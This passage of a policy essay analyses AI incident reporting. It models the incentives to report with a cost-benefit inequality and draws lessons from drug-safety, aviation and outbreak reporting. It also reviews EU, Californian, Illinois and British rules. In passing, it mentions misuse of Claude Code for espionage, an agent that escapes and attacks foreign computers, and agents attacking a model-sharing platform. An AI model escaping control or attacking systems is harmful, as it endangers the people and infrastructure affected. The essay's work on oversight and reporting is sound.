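Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten documented incidents. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The procedure worked most clearly on a campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries. Two of the escalations are harder to accept. The paper reports that a flood of sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users each escalated because of their combined severity across categories of harm. But it also states that neither reached level 4 in any single category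 by the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the procedure has no rule for combining those scores. The assessors' judgement therefore seems to have mattered more than the written threshold.

The procedure discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This is risky, since early reports of a weapons plot will often leave the role of AI unclear. Keeping such a case open until investigators know more would be safer. The test also cannot show how many false alarms the procedure would produce, because the researchers both chose and judged the ten incidents. To measure this, independent teams in several countries would have to assess the same mixture of serious and trivial incidents.

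Gomez and colleagues recognise that some harms are not discrete events. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This problem has no start date and constantly crosses borders, so the procedure would escalate it either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest handling such harms as banks handle fraud, by establishing a normal level and responding when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

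This is a sensible approach, but the outcome depends on whether the tolerance is set for the share of users who show these signs or for the number. OpenAI's figures imply about 700 million weekly users. If that number doubled and the share stayed at 0.07%, about a million people would show these signs. A tolerance for the share would trigger no response, while a tolerance for the number would trigger one even if the chatbot had become no more harmful. Neither figure shows how many people the chatbot made ill, because some would have had the same symptoms without it.

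Companies do not yet measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users who show signs of a mental health crisis, whereas Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for their potential to disempower people and found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000. A common tolerance for harm would require a shared definition of the harm and a shared unit, either users or conversations.

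## Incentives to report and what AI reporting needs

A common record is of little use if the people who know about an incident have good reasons not to report it. Those reasons lower the share of recognised events that people report (s in the earlier formula). They also vary between countries, because courts, employers and regulators do not treat people who report incidents the same way everywhere. Two countries with the same threshold and form can therefore still produce figures that are not comparable.

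A simple inequality describes the choice. Reporting pays if:

B + p × L > C

C is the burden of reporting, including the effort and any blame, legal liability or bad publicity. B is the benefit, such as legal protection or useful feedback. L is what the person or organisation would lose, including fines, if someone discovered that they had not reported the incident, and p is the chance of discovery. Few people make this calculation consciously, but it helps predict which measures will work for which incidents.

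In a hypothetical case, an AI provider finds that its model has leaked customers' private data. Reporting the leak would cost €2 million in legal fees, claims and lost business. If the provider stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being discovered and fined €15 million. The expected loss is therefore €1.5 million, so silence is cheaper. If the chance of discovery rose to 20%, the expected loss would be €3 million and reporting would be cheaper.

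Fines are much less effective for a near miss that only two engineers know about. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the fine would have to exceed €200 million to outweigh a €2 million cost of reporting. Lowering the cost of reporting is more realistic. If legal protection and a short form reduced it to €100,000, the existing €15 million fine would be enough.

### Why health professionals stay silent

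García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries. They sorted the reasons for not reporting using a list developed from the "seven deadly sins" of reporting, which Inman proposed in 1976. The table gives some of the results.

| Reason for not reporting | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
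|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, how or where to report | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time, effort or interest | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Difficulty of telling whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| No form available | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |
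| Concern about confidentiality | 9% | 13% |

Only six studies mention a lack of feedback, but on average a larger share of respondents gave that reason than gave fear of a lawsuit. The study counts in the middle column partly reflect what researchers thought to ask, so they are a poor guide to which reason matters most.

Surveys also depend on what people are willing to admit, and being busy is easier to admit than being afraid of a lawsuit. Only three of the 65 studies compared people who had reported a reaction with people who had not, and none described those who did not answer the survey. Still, the finding that ignorance and effort matter is believable because it also holds in the better-quality half of the studies. Workshops and lectures increased reporting, but the effect faded, so health services would have to repeat them.

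These results may not carry over to AI. A doctor who reports a drug reaction is usually reporting a possible fault in someone else's product, whereas an AI engineer may be reporting their own or their employer's mistake, so fear of blame is likely to matter more to the engineer. Pilots and air traffic controllers are in a similar position to the engineer.

### How aviation protects people who report

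European aviation tries to reduce that fear through just culture, a rule that protects people from punishment for honest mistakes they report, but not for gross negligence or wilful acts. Under Regulation 376/2014, authorities generally may not take action over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it. Employers may not penalise staff for such reports either, and national databases must not contain the names of the people involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, cites the regulation as evidence that a law can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

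The protection is limited because the regulation leaves national criminal law in place. Controllers have more to fear in countries with more zealous prosecutors, so s could be lower there than in other countries that apply the same regulation.

Evidence that the rules increased reporting is also limited. Europe's report frequency has risen since 2016, as it would if staff had come to trust the system, but the figures begin after the regulation started to apply, so there is no earlier period to compare them with.

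In the United States, voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System go to the space agency, NASA, rather than to the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to its database. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, but a weaker one when their mistake is unlikely to be discovered. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while a controller is watching may avoid a penalty by reporting, whereas one whose mistake nobody saw gains almost nothing from the waiver. The scheme may therefore collect a larger share of the mistakes that the FAA could have discovered anyway than of those it could not. To get reports of the others, it depends on confidentiality, an easy form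 and pilots' wish to help others.

### How companies respond to a duty to report

The law often requires companies to report incidents. Companies that sell medicines, for example, generally have to report the serious reactions they learn of. Such a duty increases L, but it also affects when and how companies report.

The period for reporting an incident usually starts when a company becomes aware of it, which gives managers a reason not to investigate closely. If they leave a strange log entry unexamined for a month, the period may start a month later. The company's lawyers may also keep the report as short as the rules allow, because an injured customer's lawyer might later read it.

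Companies can also report too much. If a company spends €500 on each report and expects to lose €100,000 for each serious incident it fails to report, it will save money by reporting any event with more than a 0.5% chance of qualifying as serious (500 / 100,000). If most of its doubtful events were just above that level, the authority would receive almost 200 reports for each one that qualified. A heavier penalty would make this worse, but a clearer threshold would help both the company and the authority.

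Who is allowed to report also matters. In 2012 the EU reformed its drug safety rules and gave consumers a legal basis for reporting suspected reactions themselves. *Trends in adverse drug reaction reporting in eight selected countries* (2025) examined reporting over the next decade in Belgium, Canada, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden and the UK. Reporting rose significantly in every country except Belgium, with annual increases ranging from 10.3% in Canada to 32.3% in Lithuania. Over ten years, those rates would multiply the number of reports by about 2.7 and 16, respectively. Consumer reports also grew relative to health professionals' reports in every country except Canada.

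The reform cannot be credited with all of this increase. Reporting also rose in countries where consumers could already report before 2012, and in Canada, where EU law does not apply. The final years included the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, and vaccines were among the most frequently reported products. The researchers asked fifteen countries for data and eight replied, so those eight may not be typical.

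The study cannot show how companies responded to the reform, because the researchers did not request separate figures for companies. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, as the study's results show. In five countries, serious reports fell relative to non-serious ones. People may have become more willing to report minor reactions, which is useful, or cautious organisations may have begun to report everything, which is less useful. Either change would produce more reports and a smaller share of serious ones.

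### Why governments may hide a problem

A government that reports a danger may harm its own trade and tourism, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. Disease outbreaks are the clearest example. The first cases of the lung disease SARS appeared in China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. Countries then revised the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such reports. A government must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency.

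Prompt reporting can still harm the country that reports. In November 2021 South Africa reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Another government that finds a new variant might reasonably consider delaying its report.

The same inequality applies to disease outbreaks. Suppose announcing an outbreak would cost a country $1 billion in trade, and concealing it would cost $3 billion if other countries found out. A government that cared only about money would stay silent if it put the chance of discovery below a third. The treaty contains no fines, but it makes discovery more likely by allowing the WHO to act on news reports and other unofficial sources and to ask the government for an explanation. Reducing the trade losses from reporting is harder, because the WHO can't force other countries to keep their borders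 open.

Governments have similar reasons not to report AI incidents. One that hosts a large developer may worry that a report would drive away the developer's foreign customers, reveal military capabilities or help a rival. The United States has nevertheless proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Such a mechanism seems most likely to work for incidents that the other country would notice anyway, such as an agent that has escaped and is attacking foreign computers. Either government could still keep quiet about a failed military test.

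Countries without a frontier developer have less to lose from openness. If they reported the harm that foreign models cause within their borders, their reports could be used to check what the developers' home governments disclose, much as the WHO uses unofficial sources to check what governments report.

### Penalties and protections in AI laws

Fines for AI providers can be far larger in the EU than in the American states. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties. Member states set many of the penalties for high-risk systems, so the incentive to report may differ within the EU. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. New York's limit for a first violation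 is also $1 million. Illinois also has civil penalties, but its act does not allow private lawsuits, according to BillTrack50.

According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's lawmakers considered a maximum fine of $10 million before settling on $1 million. California defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine cannot exceed 0.2% of such a company's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the expected fine would be $60 million in Europe and $100,000 in California. A company of that size would probably care more about its reputation, or about a lawsuit like the one California has brought against OpenAI, than about California's fine.

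The American laws offer companies confidentiality in return for reporting. California's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which later became law, does the same. Journalists and competitors therefore can't get the reports through public records requests. But the exemption alone doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy, so a company that fears a lawsuit may still write as little as possible.

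Rules on admitting fault address that fear more directly. The EU's Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps, but the facts in a report can still be damaging. The incident-reporting section of the Illinois text has no equivalent statement. California and Illinois make an exception for false statements about risk if a developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That may reassure a company that its first account of an incident can contain honest errors, although the company remains liable for the incident itself.

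If a company decides not to report an incident, its staff may be the only people who can tell the authorities. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation, and 13% received death threats. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in more than 40% of the cases. These percentages may not apply to whistleblowers in general, because researchers are less likely to notice cases that end quietly. The sample also leaves out people who were too afraid to report, so it probably understates how often fear stops people from reporting.

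The study recommends protection, anonymity and financial rewards. Money played a role in 27% of the cases, although rewards were rarely available. A large reward would raise B considerably for an employee, but it could also tempt them to wait until a small problem had become a large one. A reward that shrank with delay would reduce that temptation.

EU whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and New York's general labour law covers many independent contractors. California's SB 53 does not cover contractors, because lawmakers removed them before the bill passed. This is a serious gap if a company relies on outside testers, who may be the first to see a model misbehave. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, nevertheless welcomes the secure channel that the law gives employees and its requirement that employers post their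 rights at work.

The Illinois act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard that the company was hiding such an incident would not qualify. However, Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, which may protect a wider group. WAND's *AI regulation* quotes an Illinois legislator as saying that the state's provisions "closely mirror" those of New York and California, but small differences in who is protected could affect how many incidents each state learns about.

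### Duties for serious harm, protection for near misses

The inequality suggests treating serious harm and near misses differently. Serious harm often becomes known without a company's report, because victims complain and journalists investigate, so the threat of a fine for not reporting it is credible. Near misses leave few traces, and a company that reports one provides information that nobody else would have. A sensible system would therefore require reports of serious harm and protect voluntary reports of near misses.

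Abraham and colleagues similarly recommend liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. A credit might reduce the fine for a later, unrelated breach. Its value would depend on whether the company expected to commit one, so liability protection is probably the stronger incentive.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives an example of a hybrid system in which developers must report incidents and downstream users may do so voluntarily. This would put the duty on the organisations with the most information, but it could miss failures that appear only in use. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, describe how a telephone company's AI spam filter could block legitimate messages. India's rules on cybersecurity and data breaches would not cover such a failure,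 and the developer of the underlying model might never hear of it. They want telecom operators to report high-risk AI failures to an existing government body. They note that operators are often reluctant to disclose incidents for commercial reasons, so a voluntary scheme alone would probably receive few reports from them.

A company might report a serious incident as a near miss to gain protection. The layered record would make this harder, because an official, not the company, would apply the legal label to the recorded facts. Analysts should also count mandatory and voluntary reports separately. Totals of mandatory reports may be roughly comparable between countries with the same threshold, but totals of voluntary reports depend too much on trust to be compared.

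### Reports from users and researchers

Users and outside researchers do not have a provider's reasons to keep quiet about incidents. Illinois's emergency management agency must set up a way for both developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, which is understandable given how many it might receive. Someone could therefore report a real incident and never learn whether anyone had read the report. The health professionals' complaints about feedback suggest that such people will not report again. An automatic receipt and a short note on the outcome would take little effort.

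More reporting channels will bring more noise, because many users cannot tell a dangerous fault from an annoying answer, and a lawsuit can prompt many similar reports, as happened with docetaxel in VigiBase. Researchers can describe a fault more precisely, but they may fear that a provider will close their accounts or sue them for testing its product without permission. A law could protect them if they tested in good faith, avoided harming other users and told the provider first.

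Reports from outsiders also make it more likely that an authority will learn of an incident. A provider has less to gain from keeping quiet if it knows its users can report directly to the authority, so a public reporting channel may increase companies' own reporting even if officials find most public reports useless.

### One filing for several authorities

An AI provider with customers in many countries may have to describe the same incident on several forms with different deadlines. Since effort is one of the most common reasons incidents go unreported, a single filing that several authorities accept should increase reporting. It would also reduce duplicate reports, and the financial regulators' FIRE format already allows for such a filing.

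Illinois's act requires a state agency to identify federal rules on critical safety incidents that are at least as strict as the state's own, which could eventually allow one report to satisfy both governments. The act's reporting section lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and California's law has much the same list. Neither list includes foreign regulators or an international database. Lawmakers would probably have to add them before American officials could routinely pool such reports with other countries, as drug regulators do through VigiBase.

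Sharing also puts the company's confidential information at risk. If a report goes to four authorities, its confidentiality depends on the least careful one, and lawyers would write the report with that authority in mind. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the fault or for a court case. Authorities could share the core record widely but limit logs and trade secrets to the authority leading the investigation.

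The paper also advises using broad categories and avoiding narrative text in standardised reports, so that readers cannot identify the people involved. At least one version, such as the restricted one, should still keep the narrative, because coders may need it to reclassify old incidents.

### Auditing what companies leave out

Auditors could estimate how many incidents a company fails to report by examining a random sample of its internal records. For example, if staff at a provider flagged 200,000 possible problems in a year and the provider reported 200 incidents, auditors could check a random sample of the flagged problems against the legal definition.

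| Records checked | Qualifying incidents found | Estimated total | Likely range | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 500 | 160 to 1,170 | Between 17% and all of them |
| 20,000 | 50 | 500 | 370 to 660 | Between 30% and 54% |

The smaller sample would not justify accusing the provider, which may have reported everything, but the larger one would show clearly that many incidents were missing. Audits of this size would be expensive, though auditors could save time by checking more of the records that look serious.

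Existing audit rules are not designed to count unreported incidents. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. Because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, an auditor could find that a company's procedures were poor without counting the incidents it had failed to report.

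Audits might also discourage companies from keeping good records, since an auditor cannot sample a problem that nobody wrote down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a possible remedy, safe harbours, which are conditional protections from punishment. A company that found a violation through systematic audits, disclosed it promptly and corrected it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity. Serious cases and cases of bad faith could be excluded. Companies would then have a reason to look for their own failures, provided the penalties for those that did not look remained high enough to matter.

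Independent sources can provide a cheaper check on companies' reports. Abraham and colleagues want governments to support public incident databases and compare them with those reports. Investigators can then start with confirmed incidents that are missing from the companies' reports.

### Publishing figures without punishing candour

Official figures will influence the reports they are based on. If newspapers rank companies by their number of incidents, the most honest company may rank worst, and its managers will then have a reason to report fewer incidents. The next table compares two invented providers.

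| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 100 million |
| Incidents reported | 80 | 20 |
| Reporting share, estimated by auditors | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents per million conversations | 1 | 2 |

A looks four times as dangerous as B when only reports are counted, but B has twice as many incidents after correcting for the share of incidents each one reports. A regulator could publish the estimated rate and its range of uncertainty next to the raw count. It could also publish how quickly each provider fixed its faults, a measure that a company cannot improve by hiding faults.

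Treating more reports as a good sign in themselves, as EASA does, would also be a mistake, because companies could fill the database with trivial ones. A better goal is a high share of incidents reported, although measuring that share requires audits or other independent data.

California and Illinois are to publish anonymised summaries, which avoids ranking companies. California must begin its annual incident reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, and the Illinois act sets a date of 1 January 2029. Anonymity will be hard to maintain because so few companies develop frontier models. A summary that mentioned agents attacking a platform for sharing models would have identified OpenAI, and other developers might learn very little from one vague enough to prevent this.

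### Accountability, secrecy and relocation

Critics can fairly object that immunity lets companies escape responsibility. A pilot who admits to an honest mistake may have had little power over the conditions that caused it, but an AI provider worth hundreds of billions of dollars chose how much to spend on safety. It therefore makes sense to protect engineers more than their employers. A law could protect companies that report near misses, since no victim would lose compensation. After serious harm, it could keep the report itself out of evidence but let victims sue using anything they found independently. Wilful acts and gross negligence would remain punishable in every case, as they are under just culture.

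Secrecy is a harder problem because citizens can't check whether a regulator has ignored a warning if incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The public learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from the companies involved, not from an official report, and companies will not always be so open. Confidentiality seems justified for near misses, which few companies would otherwise disclose, and for incidents involving a security hole that hasn't been fixed. Indefinite confidentiality is much harder to justify after someone has died. Governments could publish reports of serious incidents after a fixed period, naming the company and removing only details that would help an attacker. Some companies would still report less than they would under complete secrecy, but that may be acceptable.

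Strict reporting rules might also drive companies to more lenient countries, though moving its headquarters would not help a company much, because Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies where the incident occurs. To avoid the rule, the company would have to leave the EU market, or at least delay its products there. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that providers have a cheaper option, which is to sell the same model everywhere but provide full documentation only to European customers and the minimum elsewhere. If so, strict rules are unlikely to drive many companies away, but people in countries with weak rules will learn less about the same faults.

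Schwab and colleagues also cite the counterargument that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would cost too much. This may be true of safeguards built into a model, but it is less convincing for incident reports, which a company can easily send to one government and not another. Only an agreement between governments to share reports would solve this problem.

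### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use of AI for good. Under the second, developers would be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents".

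The plan is still at an early stage. Burnham called the four principles the start of a conversation (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain hopes for agreement at the November 2027 summit, though Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to come sooner. The government has not set a date for its own AI law.

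None of the published principles defines an incident, sets a deadline or protects anyone who reports one. The compact might not create any duties either. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was not seeking to "mandate requirements for frontier developers" and would help the industry to develop standards. Voluntary standards can still have an effect if customers and insurers come to expect and enforce them. But a voluntary promise to report quickly does little to change what a developer can expect to lose by not reporting, especially when outsiders are unlikely to discover the incident.

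Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He took this as a sign that "something is changing", and so large a rise is probably due in part to more attacks. But victims may also have become better at recognising AI's role or more willing to report it. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, could increase the count again even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

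Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the United States and China to take part. Most of the strongest models are developed in those two countries, and an agreement without them would depend largely on what foreign companies chose to disclose. The American proposal for a notification mechanism suggests that at least the United States sees some value in exchanging warnings. But a private channel between two governments would not give other countries the data they need to compare incidents. For that, G20 members would have to agree on a common core record, allow their regulators to share it and protect the people who supply it.
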